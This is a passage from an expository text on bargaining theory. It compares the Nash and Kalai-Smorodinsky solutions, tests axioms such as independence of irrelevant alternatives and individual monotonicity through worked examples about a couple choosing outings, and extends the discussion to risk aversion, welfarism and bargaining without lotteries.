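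For the first half of the proof, if the chosen agreement beats all the others in a set, it still beats those that remain when some are removed. For the other half, we say that x beats y if the rule ever chooses x from a set that contains y. This comparison fails only if y also beats x, meaning that the rule chooses x from a set S containing y, and y from a set T containing x. The agreements common to S and T form a set that contains both x and y. By IIA, the rule must choose x from this set because it chose x from S, and must choose y because it chose y from T. This is impossible, since a rule makes only one choice from each set.

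Peters and Wakker showed that, with two players, a rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and is also Pareto optimal and continuous maximises some numerical function, as though the pair had a utility function of their own. For Nash's rule, that function is the product of the gains. Peters and Wakker suggest that Nash had something like this in mind when he argued that it is easier to agree on a choice from a smaller set. A smaller set gives the players fewer comparisons to agree on.

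The KS rule cannot work by any such comparison. Before the concert hall introduces its ballot, the rule chooses (0.77, 0.77) although (0.91, 0.73) is possible. After the ballot it chooses (0.91, 0.73), although (0.77, 0.77) is still possible. The reversal also creates a bad incentive, because Ana would gain by persuading the hall to hold a ballot even though the couple never meant to give the concert more than a 23% chance. Under Nash's rule a player can't gain by removing agreements that nobody was going to choose. The argument from incentives therefore works for both axioms, since monotonicity removes Ben's reason to make the match worse for himself and IIA removes Ana's reason to restrict the concert.

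The defence's weak point is its assumption that the pair should have a ranking. A person whose choices reverse in this way seems confused, because their preferences have not changed. But Ana and Ben each have their own preferences, and these conflict over every agreement on the frontier. If each bases their claim on the best they could hope for, the ballot weakens Ben's claim, and the couple's choice can change without either of them being inconsistent.

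Binmore, who supports Nash's solution, also rejects the idea of a group preference, because the pair would then refuse risks that both members wanted to take. Suppose one agreement gives Ana and Ben 2.1 each, and they could instead toss a coin between (1, 4) and (4, 1). The toss is worth 2.5 to each, so both prefer it. But either result of the toss has a product of 4, and the sure agreement has a product of 4.41, so a single person who ranked outcomes by the product would refuse to toss.

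Nash's rule avoids this result by applying the product to the expected utilities, so the toss counts as (2.5, 2.5). The pair's ranking then violates the independence condition of expected utility theory, since a mixture of two equally good outcomes ranks above either. This weakens the argument from consistency, because if a pair of bargainers ought to choose as one rational person would, it should satisfy both conditions, and Nash's rule satisfies IIA but not independence. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group that satisfies all the conditions of expected utility theory and respects its members' shared preferences must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of their utilities.

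IIA does not always lead to a coherent ranking either. Peters and Wakker found a discontinuous, Pareto-optimal rule for two players that satisfies IIA but whose choices form a cycle. It chooses (9, 1) over (4, 8), (4, 8) over (8, 4), (8, 4) over (1, 9), and (1, 9) over (9, 1). Continuity rules out such cycles for two players but not for three, so with three or more players a defender of consistency needs a stronger axiom than IIA.

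### Fairness when the exchange rate is unknown

Mariotti agrees with Binmore that IIA is not a convincing requirement for a fair arbitrator, but argues that Nash's solution is fair on other grounds. The argument uses the Suppes-Sen principle, which rules out an agreement if another possible agreement would be better for both players, either as it stands or with their payoffs swapped.

Suppose for the moment that Ana's and Ben's utilities are comparable. One agreement gives Ana 3 and Ben 5, and another gives Ana 6 and Ben 4. Ben prefers the first. But the second gives the worse-off person 4 instead of 3 and the better-off person 6 instead of 5, so anyone impartial between Ana and Ben should prefer it. This principle is weak enough that utilitarians, who maximise the sum, and egalitarians, who look after the worse-off player, can both accept it.

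An arbitrator usually cannot find out how Ana's units of utility compare with Ben's. Mariotti's arbitrator therefore looks for a scale-invariant rule whose choices satisfy the Suppes-Sen principle whatever the true exchange rate between those units is. Mariotti proved that Nash's rule is the only one.

Nash's agreement N = (n₁, n₂) always passes. An agreement that was better for both players, with or without exchanging their names, would have a higher product than n₁n₂, and no possible agreement does. Changing the scale does not change which agreement has the highest product, so N passes on every scale.

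Now take any other agreement s = (s₁, s₂) at which both players gain, and multiply player 1's utilities by a number λ. Then s becomes (λs₁, s₂) and N becomes (λn₁, n₂), or (n₂, λn₁) with the names exchanged. This is better than s for both players if

n₂ > λs₁ and λn₁ > s₂,

that is, if λ lies between s₂/n₁ and n₂/s₁. Such a λ exists whenever s₂/n₁ is less than n₂/s₁, which is the same as s₁s₂ < n₁n₂. The inequality holds because N has the largest product. (If s gives player 1 nothing, any large enough λ will do, and if it gives player 2 nothing, any small enough λ will.) So there is a scale on which the principle rejects s. A scale-invariant rule that chose s from the original problem would have to choose it on that scale too, so it would break the principle.

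In S₂ the KS solution is (0.769, 0.769) and Nash's is (1, 0.7), so λ can be any number between 0.77 and 0.91. With λ = 0.8 the KS solution becomes (0.615, 0.769) and Nash's becomes (0.8, 0.7). Exchanging the names turns Nash's into (0.7, 0.8), which is better in both places. Here is how the two compare for other values of λ:

| λ | KS: worse-off player | KS: better-off player | Nash: worse-off player | Nash: better-off player |
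|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 1.50 |

The principle rules out the KS solution at 0.8 and 0.9. In the other rows, one solution is better for the worse-off player and the other is better for the better-off player, so the principle rules out neither.

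Mariotti also gives a problem in which the KS solution fails without any rescaling. The possible agreements are the convex hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.625, 1) and (1.125, 0). The KS solution is about (0.78, 0.69), but the players could also reach (0.725, 0.8). Swapping the two payoffs in that agreement gives (0.8, 0.725), which is better for both players than the KS solution.

One could object that exchanging the names may produce an agreement the players cannot reach, and that such agreements should not count. Mariotti answers that the theorem still holds if the principle applies only when the chosen agreement is also possible with the names exchanged. In S₂ with λ = 0.8, for instance, the exchanged KS agreement (0.769, 0.615) is possible, since player 2 can get up to 0.71 when player 1 gets 0.769.

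A defender who keeps IIA arrives at the same principle. Suppose a weakly Pareto-optimal and symmetric rule that satisfies IIA chooses s, although some possible agreement t is better for both players than (s₂, s₁). Since the players can throw utility away, they can also reach (s₂, s₁). The triangle with corners (0, 0), s and (s₂, s₁) therefore lies inside the original set, and by IIA the rule must choose s from it. The triangle is symmetric, so s gives both players the same utility. But then s equals (s₂, s₁), so t is better than s for both players, which violates weak Pareto optimality. An arbitrator who accepts these three axioms therefore respects the Suppes-Sen principle without having set out to compare anyone's utilities.

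### Exchanging names without a common unit

The obvious reply is that names can be exchanged only if Ana's 0.7 and Ben's 0.7 mean the same thing, and von Neumann-Morgenstern scales don't establish that they do. For anyone who thinks that comparisons between people are meaningless, the λ = 0.8 row of the table describes no possible fact and so shows no fault in the KS solution.

Mariotti answers that the true exchange rate may exist even though nobody can discover it. He quotes Jon Elster and John Roemer, who compare it to whether it was raining when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, a question that has an answer even though we can't find it out. An arbitrator who takes this view has a reason to choose so that nobody could later prove the choice unfair if the exchange rate became known.

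That defence works best when the arbitrator knows nothing about the exchange rate. If the arbitrator in S₂ has reason to think that λ is close to 1, the Suppes-Sen principle rules out neither solution, and an egalitarian would choose the KS solution because it leaves the worse-off player with 0.77 instead of 0.70. Once comparisons are meaningful, scale invariance is also harder to defend, because it prevents the arbitrator from using even good evidence about them.

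Mariotti claims only that Nash's solution is fair when the disagreement point ought to count and only utilities matter. Luke and Matthew's case may not meet these conditions. Matthew gets most of the evenings partly because he minds less than Luke does when both play at once, and one can doubt that this gives him a just claim to them. The theorem also doesn't remove player 2's complaint about S₂. An arbitrator who follows Mariotti gives player 2 less in S₂ than in S₁, and can say only that every other scale-invariant rule sometimes violates the Suppes-Sen principle.

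### The smaller payoff and the sum

*Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch 2019) shows that losses like player 2's always come with some compensation. When the set of possible agreements grows, a fall in either the smaller of the two payoffs under Nash's rule or their sum comes with a rise in the other. From S₁ to S₂, the smaller payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.70, and the sum rises from 1.5 to 1.7.

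When the feasible set grows, the Nash solution can lower the smaller payoff only if it raises the sum of the payoffs, and can lower the sum only if it raises the smaller payoff. This is because the highest product cannot fall when the set grows. Two numbers with a given sum have a larger product the closer they are to each other, so the product would fall if the smaller payoff fell and the sum did not rise. It would also fall if the sum fell and the smaller payoff did not rise.

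Since Nash's rule is scale invariant, this holds at any exchange rate. If player 1's utilities are multiplied by 0.1, the payoffs change from (0.075, 0.75) in S₁ to (0.1, 0.7) in S₂. The sum falls from 0.825 to 0.8, and the smaller payoff rises.

The KS rule does not have this property. If the sailing trip Ana hears of is worth 1.5 to her, the KS solution moves from (1, 1) to (1.125, 0.75), so the smaller payoff and the sum both fall. Under Nash's rule the couple still goes to the lake. Rachmilevitch proved that, given other standard axioms, Nash's is the only two-player rule under which the smaller payoff and the sum never both fall in this way.

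A critic can accept all of this and still object on player 2's behalf, because the extra utility in S₂ goes to player 1. The result also fails with three or more players. In that case, every rule that maximises a symmetric and strictly concave measure of social welfare, including Nash's, violates the condition in some problem, and no rule satisfies it together with the other standard axioms.

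## Did the options improve or did the preferences change?

The problems S₁ and S₂ are sets of utility pairs, which do not show why a player's utilities rose. When Ben's old friend decided to go to the football match, the match itself became a better outing. The numbers would be the same if no friend were coming but Ben had come to like football over the past season. Suppose he once liked the match no better than staying at home, and now likes it as much as a 70% chance of the concert. His utility for the match again rises from 0 to 0.7, and Nash's rule again selects the match instead of the lake.

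In the story with the friend, Ben's preferences stay the same throughout, and he ends up with something he likes less than what he had. He considers a day at the lake as good as a 75% chance of the concert, and a match with his friend as good as a 70% chance.

In the story where Ben's tastes change, the lake was worth 0.75 on his old scale and the match is worth 0.70 on his new one. We chose to set home at 0 and the concert at 1 on both scales, so the concert would still count as 1 even if Ben now enjoyed every outing, including the concert, more than he used to. The fall from 0.75 to 0.70 therefore does not show that he is worse off. Ben can still complain that he would rather be at the lake, which he ranks above the match under both his old and new tastes. But that complaint is about which outing he gets, and individual monotonicity compares only utilities.

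Welfare economists face the same ambiguity. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, describe two people who get 40 and 70 units of well-being from one policy and 50 each from another. If everyone's well-being halves and the unit of measurement halves too, the numbers stay the same, so a rule that uses only the numbers cannot respond to the loss. Morreau and Weymark quote a 1977 article in which the economist Amartya Sen made the converse point that if everyone's numbers double, people may be better off, or someone may have halved the unit.

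### A pie that stays the same

Suppose two players divide a pie, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. Player 1's utility is their share x, and player 2's is their share y. Both Nash's rule and the KS rule give each player half.

Now suppose player 2 becomes averse to risk, like the candidate country in the tariff negotiation, so that their utility is √y. They would be as happy with a quarter of the pie for certain as with an even chance of the whole pie. The possible divisions of the pie are the same as before, but player 2's utility is higher at every division except the two extremes. Half the pie now gives them a utility of 0.71 instead of 0.5. Each player's maximum utility is still 1, so the ideal point stays at (1, 1). Individual monotonicity therefore treats the change as an improvement in player 2's prospects.

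As in that negotiation, player 2's share falls to a third under Nash's rule and to about 0.38 under the KS rule. Their utility rises under both rules, though, and the gap between share and utility widens as player 2 becomes more cautious:

| Player 2's utility | Nash: share | Nash: utility | KS: share | KS: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| square root of y | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
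| fourth root of y | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| tenth root of y | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

In the last row, Nash's rule gives player 2 an eleventh of the pie and a utility of 0.79. The utility is high because a very cautious person would rather have a small certain slice than take even a modest risk of getting nothing for a chance at the whole pie. Greater caution brings the utilities of slices of very different sizes close to 1. But player 2 has less pie than before, and would prefer the old half share under both the old preferences and the new ones.

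The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies individual monotonicity and still cuts player 2's share. So anyone who wants the axiom to protect people from getting less when their position "improves" has to say what kind of improvement they mean.

### Risk aversion

The pie example illustrates a general result: against the same opponent, a more risk-averse player gets less under both Nash's rule and the KS rule. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler published the two theorems in 1981, and *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates them.

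One player is more risk-averse than another if the first player's utility function is an increasing, concave function of the second's, such as its square root. If both utility functions run from 0 for breakdown to 1 for the whole pie, the more risk-averse player's function is higher at every share in between. So in a pie-sharing problem, making a player more risk-averse raises the frontier in that player's favour without moving the ideal point.

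The KS rule then gives the cautious player, player 2, less pie because it equalises the two utilities. At the old division, player 2's utility now exceeds player 1's, so some of the pie must move to player 1 to make them equal again. Nash's rule also gives player 2 less, but because it compares percentage gains. At an even split, 1% more pie raises player 1's utility by 1% but player 2's by only 0.5%.

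Rausser and Simon argue that the result is fragile. They compare a benchmark bargainer with one who is more averse to every risk except those that involve breakdown or something almost as bad. No matter how narrow that exception is, the second bargainer can be tougher than the first against every opponent. Under Nash's rule, a player's attitude toward risks affects the agreement only when those risks include bad outcomes.

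The theorems also assume that the agreements are riskless. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can be an advantage when the players bargain over risky agreements. Suppose two players can start a venture that has an even chance of paying $10. If it fails, player 2 loses a $2 deposit. They bargain over s, the part of the $10 that player 2 receives.

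If neither player minds risk, the expected gains are (10 − s)/2 for player 1 and (s − 2)/2 for player 2, and both rules set s at $6. If player 2 minds each dollar lost twice as much as they value a dollar gained, their expected utility falls to (s − 4)/2, and both rules set s at $7, because player 1 has to offer more to make the venture attractive. Player 2's payment rises while their utility falls from 2 to 1.5. This is the reverse of what happened with the pie, and it again shows that changes in the players' utilities need not match changes in what they receive.

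### Nash's solution without utilities

Nash's solution can be stated without utilities. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, describe a bargaining problem by its physical agreements, the event of disagreement, and each player's preferences among lotteries over these. Write px for the lottery that gives agreement x with probability p and disagreement otherwise. An agreement y is then the Nash solution if it meets the following condition for every agreement x and every probability p:

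If one player prefers px to y, the other player likes py at least as much as x.

Under this condition, whenever one player would accept a given risk of breakdown to get x instead of y, the other would accept the same risk to keep y. Zeuthen's risk limits also compare the players' willingness to risk a breakdown.

For players who maximise expected utility, the condition picks the largest product. Suppose player 1 would gain from x. They prefer px to y when p·u₁(x) is greater than u₁(y), that is, when p is above u₁(y)/u₁(x). For every such p, player 2 must be willing to hold on to y, so p·u₂(y) must be at least u₂(x). Taking p down to its limit gives

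u₁(y)u₂(y) ≥ u₁(x)u₂(x).

The same argument with the players exchanged covers the agreements that player 2 prefers.

We can test the even split this way when player 2's utility is √y. Player 1 would accept a 15% risk of breakdown to get 0.6 of the pie instead of 0.5, because 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51. If player 2 insists on half at the same risk, their expected utility is 0.85 × √0.5, or about 0.60. Accepting the remaining 0.4 gives them a certain utility of √0.4, or about 0.63. Player 2 would rather give way, so the even split is not the Nash solution. If player 1 gets two thirds, no such challenge succeeds.

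Rubinstein and colleagues characterise this solution with revised versions of Nash's axioms, and their definition also covers players who do not maximise expected utility. In their theory the set of agreements is fixed and only preferences vary, so the utility frontier can rise only if someone's preferences change.

In that setting, individual monotonicity is an odd requirement. If player 2 comes to regard every compromise as equivalent to a higher chance of getting the whole pie, the rule must not give them a compromise they now regard as equivalent to a lower chance than their old compromise was. It is hard to see how violating this would wrong player 2, since the requirement is not about how much pie they get.

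### What a set of utilities leaves out

The solutions of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky treat the two stories about the football match alike, because each assigns the same outcome to any two problems with the same utilities. The economist John Roemer attacked this assumption, known as welfarism, in a 1986 paper on bargaining theory and distributive justice. According to a reply by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Roemer concluded that principles of justice must take into account which goods people are dividing, not just how far the goods satisfy their preferences.

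Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, agreed with this conclusion and generally with Roemer's criticisms of bargaining theory, but disputed some of Roemer's other arguments. In one of Scanlon's own examples, some people's religion burdens them with guilt, which may lower their utility. Scanlon thinks it would be odd to compensate them for this, because they see their beliefs as convictions, not as bad luck.

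Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, point out that a fifty-fifty split of a single good is not a bargaining solution in Nash's sense. A rule that always split the pie evenly would give player 2 half whether their utility was y or √y. Welfarism excludes this rule because it is defined by shares of the pie, and a solution in Nash's theory can depend only on utilities.

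de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, gives five problems that all have the same set of utility pairs, namely those that add up to at most 4. In one of them, two people who are neutral towards risk share four dollars. In another, they share the same four dollars, but one of them loves risk and the other is averse to it. In a third, they allocate four apples and four bananas, with different tastes in fruit. The first of these problems is plainly symmetric, and it is reasonable to expect the players to take two dollars each. Nash's symmetry axiom treats the other two as symmetric as well, although the players' positions in them have no clear relation to each other.

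The same holds for the axioms in dispute. One utility set may lie inside another because someone added agreements or because the two sets describe unrelated problems. De Clippel writes that this creates a "mismatch" between what the axioms seem to mean and what they require.

An example of Roemer's, which de Clippel also discusses, illustrates a drawback of welfarism. Two risk-neutral players can agree on any lottery over three outcomes: the first player gets a silver dollar, the second gets a Rolls-Royce, or neither gets anything. Every welfarist rule that is efficient, symmetric and scale invariant, including Nash's rule and the KS rule, gives each player an even chance of their prize. Roemer expected real bargainers to give the first player a much higher chance of the dollar. De Clippel jokes that he would give up any chance of the dollar, because giving someone a Rolls-Royce would be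 worth more to him, but the theory assumes that the players care only about what they get themselves.

### Nash's axioms for real agreements

De Clippel restates Nash's axioms so that they apply directly to agreements and preferences. Each agreement gives each player a bundle of goods, and the players can also agree on lotteries. IIA applies when some agreements become unavailable but the players' preferences stay the same. Symmetry becomes anonymity, which requires that swapping the players' options and tastes also swaps their outcomes.

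Many rules satisfy the restated axioms. One of them compares agreements by the certain amount of money that each player considers as good as the agreement, and selects the agreement for which the smaller of the two amounts is largest. If one player could win $1 and the other $1,000, and neither minded risk, this rule would give the first player a 99.9% chance of the dollar, much as Roemer expected.

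De Clippel rules out such alternatives by also requiring that the outcome stay the same when the players' preferences change only over things that no available agreement gives them. In the lottery between $1 and $1,000, neither player can get 50 cents for certain, so how much they would like 50 cents must not affect the outcome. Any solution derived from a model of the talks themselves satisfies this condition, provided that every possible outcome of the talks is an available agreement.

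This is enough to recover the even odds. Suppose the first player could win $1,000 and the second could win $100. Each player only compares their prize with nothing, so we can change their tastes for other amounts as we like. Let the second player value each dollar at one unit. Let the first player do the same up to $90, and value the remaining $910 at 10 units in total. Both prizes are then worth 100 units.

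Next, we add two agreements, one that gives the first player $90 and the second $10, and one that does the reverse. All four agreements now lie on one straight line in the players' utilities. So if the rule picks some lottery over the prizes, there is a lottery over the two new agreements that each player likes just as much. (If the odds are very uneven, we need a more uneven split than 90 to 10.) De Clippel assumes that a rule that picks one lottery also picks any other that each player likes just as much, so the rule picks this one too. By IIA, it must still pick this lottery when the prizes are removed. But then the players have mirror-image options and identical tastes for the amounts on offer, so the odds must be even, which means they were even for the prizes too.

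The rest follows Nash's triangle proof, except that the triangle's two far corners are now agreements added to the menu. Nash's rule is the only one that also meets the other conditions, which include efficiency and a gain for both players. So Nash's result holds without welfarism as a separate assumption.

De Clippel's *conditional monotonicity* is a version of individual monotonicity for real agreements. It requires that neither player end up worse off when agreements are added to a problem, the players' preferences stay the same, and no new agreement is better for either player than the best they could get before. The story with the friend meets these conditions because the couple can still go to the lake, and the new outing, a match with the friend, is no better for Ana than the old match and worse for Ben than the concert. Yet Nash's rule moves Ben from the lake to an outing he likes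 less. Nash's rule satisfies all of de Clippel's other conditions and violates this one, so the 1975 objection does not depend on welfarism either.

The result for the KS rule is more limited. With conditional monotonicity in place of IIA, it is the only rule that meets de Clippel's conditions when the players bargain over two or more goods, but not when they bargain over money alone. The proof needs one bundle that can stand in for both players' prizes. It uses the bundle at which the indifference lines of two people with different tastes cross, and with a single good there are no such lines. The published version, *On the redundancy of the implicit welfarist axiom in bargaining theory* (de Clippel 2015), keeps this contrast and extends the result for Nash's rule to some preferences that depart from expected utility.

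### Better technology

Chen and Maskin study a case in which the improvement is clearly real. Two players bargain over how to divide a stock of inputs, but they care about the output that each produces for themselves from their share. Under Chen and Maskin's axiom of technological monotonicity, if neither player's technology gets worse and at least one player's gets better, neither player may end up with less. Chen and Maskin defend the axiom on the grounds that if the players are partners in a joint enterprise, it is fair for both to share in the benefits of progress, and that a player who could lose from an improvement in the other's technology might have a reason to damage the other's equipment.

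The 1975 example fits this model closely. Suppose there is one unit of input to divide, and player 1 can get one unit of output from it. Player 2's old machine makes 0.75 from the first quarter of the input and another 0.25 from the rest. The possible outputs are exactly S₁, and under Nash's rule player 2 gets a quarter of the input and produces 0.75. Now player 2 buys a machine that makes 0.70 from the first hundredth of the input and 0.30 from the rest. It produces more than the old one from any amount of input short of the whole. But Nash's rule now gives player 2 only a hundredth of the input, which produces 0.70. This is a loss of actual output, so player 2 would do better not to use the new machine. Under the KS rule, player 2 would get about 23% of the input and produce 0.77.

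Suppose instead that the input is a pie, and that player 2's appetite changes the way the machine did. Nash's rule would give player 2 a hundredth of the pie instead of a quarter. Player 2's utility still falls from 0.75 to 0.70, but it no longer measures how badly player 2 has done.

Technological monotonicity is weaker than Kalai's strong monotonicity, which applies whenever the set of possible utilities grows. Chen and Maskin give an example in which player 1's technology improves and player 2's gets worse, yet the utility set grows. Strong monotonicity then requires that player 2 not lose, while technological monotonicity does not apply. A rule that always divides the input evenly therefore satisfies technological monotonicity but violates strong monotonicity.

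Chen and Maskin arrive at the egalitarian solution, the only efficient rule that satisfies technological monotonicity and gives players with identical technologies the same utility. Dividing the input evenly does not qualify because it can be inefficient. If a technology yields little until it has most of the input, both players may prefer a lottery for the whole stock.

The egalitarian solution compares utilities between people. To set the scales, Chen and Maskin suggest assigning a utility of 1 to the best outcome each player could have under any possible technology, if the player can imagine it. Unlike the ideal point, this standard does not change when a machine improves, but the method still stipulates that the two players' best outcomes are equal in utility.

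Yoshihara (2005), in *Solidarity and Cooperative Bargaining Solutions*, considers people with unequal skills who bargain over what they produce. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Yoshihara holds that society should compensate people for low skills but not for expensive tastes, which make a person need more goods to reach the same satisfaction. If all of someone's utilities halve, we may have changed the unit, or the person may have developed expensive tastes. Nash's scale invariance requires a bargaining rule to ignore both changes. Ignoring the first is justified because the choice of unit is arbitrary, and ignoring the second is justified, on Yoshihara's view, because society shouldn't compensate people for expensive tastes.

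Ideally, a rule would ignore changes in the intensity of people's tastes and never leave anyone worse off when skills improve. No bargaining solution does both. If we weaken the requirement about skills in one way, Nash's solution is the only efficient and symmetric one that meets both requirements, and if we weaken it in another, the KS solution is. Yoshihara finds the version that leads to Nash's solution more ethically attractive.

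### Which story each side needs

Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection depends on reading the change as an improvement in the options. Their claim that player 2 has good reason to demand more depends on there being more to get. Ben can also call off his friend, but he can't undo a change in his own tastes. He could hide his new liking for football, but hiding one's tastes can benefit a player under the KS rule too.

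A defender of Nash's rule can deny that player 2 has lost anything only in the story where tastes change. In the story of the friend and the machine, player 2 does lose, so the defender has to appeal to bargaining strength instead. That argument works equally well in both stories, because it depends only on what each player would risk by holding out, and the utilities that determine this risk are the same in both. The defender can then explain why player 2 gives way while admitting the loss.

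The defence of IIA relies on a change in options rather than tastes. Nash appealed to a promise not to look outside a smaller set, which makes sense if the museum shuts. If Ben instead stops liking museums, the set of outings is the same, so the couple has nothing to promise.

But with real options IIA is open to doubt as well, because a player can use lopsided agreements as bargaining chips. In Luce and Raiffa's game A, player 2 could offer to give up every agreement that pays player 2 more than 50 if player 1 gives up every agreement that pays player 1 more than 5. In game B player 2 has no such agreements to give up, while player 1 still has all of theirs, yet IIA requires the same outcome in both games.

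## When agreements cannot be mixed by lottery

Most of the problems so far let the players agree on a lottery when no single outing suits both, but many negotiations do not. Parents may refuse to let chance decide where their child will live, and a company's rules may forbid its board to decide by lottery. The possible agreements are then a few separate points, and the players cannot obtain the payoffs on the lines between them.

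In their survey *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, Xu and Yoshihara (2020) note that convexity rests on two assumptions, that the players maximise expected utility and that they can use lotteries. They also cite the economist Bishop, who showed in 1960 that two firms with unequal marginal costs can face a non-convex set of possible profits.

Utility numbers are still meaningful when lotteries are unavailable, because people can have preferences among lotteries that nobody offers them. Nagahisa and Tanaka studied bargaining over finite lists of agreements in *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2002). In the Japanese version, *Kalai-Smorodinsky解の公理化* (2002), they interpret such lists as cases where the players lack a randomising device.

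### The 1975 example as a bare list

Without lotteries, S₁ shrinks to the four points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3/4, 3/4), and S₂ to (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.7). Nash's rule still moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7), so player 2 still ends up with less. But the objection no longer works, because S₂ is not at least as good for player 2 at every payoff to player 1. In S₁, player 2 can get 0.75 while player 1 gets 0.75. In S₂, player 2 can get at most 0.7 if player 1 is to get 0.75 or more. Individual monotonicity therefore does not apply, and the KS rule also picks (1, 0.7) from S₂. In the original S₂, player 2 could get 0.775 while player 1 got 0.75, but only from a lottery with a 3/4 chance of (1, 0.7) and a 1/4 chance of (0, 1).

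The conflict returns if (3/4, 3/4) stays on the list, as the lake did on Ana and Ben's menu of three outings.

Ben's worst loss is smaller with lotteries than without them. With lotteries, he loses at most 0.15, which happens when the match is worth 0.6 to him. Without them, the couple switch from the lake to the match as soon as its value to him passes 0.5625, the Nash product at the lake. His payoff then drops from 0.75 to barely more than 0.5625, a loss of almost 0.1875.

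Allowing lotteries can also hurt Ben. If the match is worth 0.55 to him, Nash's rule picks the lake when lotteries are not allowed, and he gets 0.75. With lotteries, he gets 0.675. Every earlier outing is still possible and both players' best outcomes are unchanged, so this is another violation of individual monotonicity.

### Both rules without lotteries

Nash's rule still selects every agreement with the largest product. The KS rule needs adjusting, because the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point may miss every agreement on a list. Nagahisa and Tanaka therefore use Kıbrıs's version, which selects every agreement at which the smaller of the two players' fractions is largest. Haake and Trockel (2007) also use it in *On Maskin monotonicity of solution based social choice rules*.

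Without lotteries, either rule may select several agreements. Agreements can tie for the largest product, which lotteries made impossible. Xu and Yoshihara give the example of (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), which all have the product 36. Nash's rule selects all three, so the players need another way to choose among them. The KS rule selects only (6, 6), where the smaller fraction is 1/2, compared with 1/3 at the other two. Xu and Yoshihara propose using the KS criterion to break ties in Nash's rule, which here also gives (6, 6).

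Nash's symmetry condition has to change as well. *Rational Bargaining*, by Philipp Peitler, gives the symmetric list (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), in which the players get equal utilities only if they fail to agree. Nash's condition would therefore force them into disagreement. The usual replacement requires that if a rule accepts an agreement from a symmetric set, it also accept the agreement with the players' payoffs exchanged. Nash's condition combined two ideas, that the players' names should not matter and that players in the same position should get the same. The two ideas coincide in convex problems with a single solution. Without convexity, a rule can satisfy the first and still accept only unequal agreements.

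### The KS rule also stops being monotonic

An example by J. V. Howard, retold by Haake and Trockel, is awkward for both rules. Two players can agree on A, worth 1 to each of them, or B, worth 2 to player 2 and nothing to player 1. Nash's rule picks A. If B's value to player 1 rises to 0.75, Nash's rule switches to B, because the product of the players' values is 1.5 for B and 1 for A. The improvement in B therefore reduces player 1's payoff from 1 to 0.75.

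The KS rule does the same on this list. The ideal point is (1, 2) throughout. At A the fractions are 1 and 1/2, so the smaller one is 1/2. At B they were 0 and 1 and are now 3/4 and 1, so the rule also switches to B. Player 1 is protected if the players can use lotteries. There is also a way to protect player 1 without them, if the players can throw utility away and the rule insists on equal fractions:

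| Version of the KS rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| List only, largest smaller fraction | (1, 1) | (0.75, 2) |
| Utility can be thrown away, equal fractions | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 1.5) |
| Lotteries allowed | (0.67, 1.33) | (0.83, 1.67) |

Player 1 never loses in the last two rows, but in the second row the players waste utility to keep their fractions equal. Before the change, player 1 gives up half the value of A, and player 2 gains nothing.

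Nagahisa and Tanaka give a still simpler case. The KS rule picks (1, 2) from (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 2). If (1.5, 1.5) is added to the list, the rule picks that instead, and player 2 loses 0.5. Nash's rule makes the same choices.

No other rule that picks one agreement can do much better. If a second list has (2, 1) in place of the first list's (1, 2), any rule that gives both players something when it can must pick (1, 2) from the first list and (2, 1) from the second. If both agreements are on one list, each player's best possible utility is still 3, so individual monotonicity requires at least 2 for each player, and no agreement on the list gives them that. Without lotteries, then, no rule that picks one agreement and gives both players something when it can satisfies the 1975 axiom, so a critic of Nash's rule cannot claim that the KS rule does.

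Nagahisa and Tanaka therefore replace the axiom with a weaker one. It applies when the list grows, the ideal point stays the same, and some agreement now gives each player more than the least that player could get under the rule's earlier choices. The least that each player can get under the new choices must then rise too. The weaker axiom doesn't apply to their example, because no agreement there is better than (1, 2) for both players.

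Monotonicity still distinguishes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky (KS) rules when lotteries are unavailable. Suppose a concert is worth (0, 1) to Ana and Ben, a match (1, 0) and a trip to the lake (0.5, 0.5). Both rules pick the lake. Then two new outings become available, a better lake worth (0.55, 0.55) and a better match worth (1, 0.4). The KS rule picks the better lake. Nash's rule picks the better match, so Ben's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the better lake would have given both of them more than the original one.

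### Independence when the ideal point stays the same

Nagahisa and Tanaka proved that the KS rule is the only one that satisfies this axiom together with continuity, the weaker symmetry condition, scale invariance and a weakened form of IIA. Weakened IIA applies only when removing possible agreements leaves both players' best possible utilities unchanged.

Full Pareto optimality can't be added to these conditions. In a list with (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5), the smaller fraction is 0.5 at each of the last two agreements, so the KS rule accepts both, although (1, 0.5) is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Imai's version of the rule breaks such ties by comparing the larger fractions, which removes (0.8, 0.5), but it is not continuous.

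If the players can throw utility away but cannot use lotteries, the theorem needs no monotonicity axiom. Xu and Yoshihara's working paper *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (2004), whose results they published in 2006, characterises the equal-fractions version of the KS rule by weak Pareto optimality, equal payoffs in symmetric problems, scale invariance and weakened IIA.

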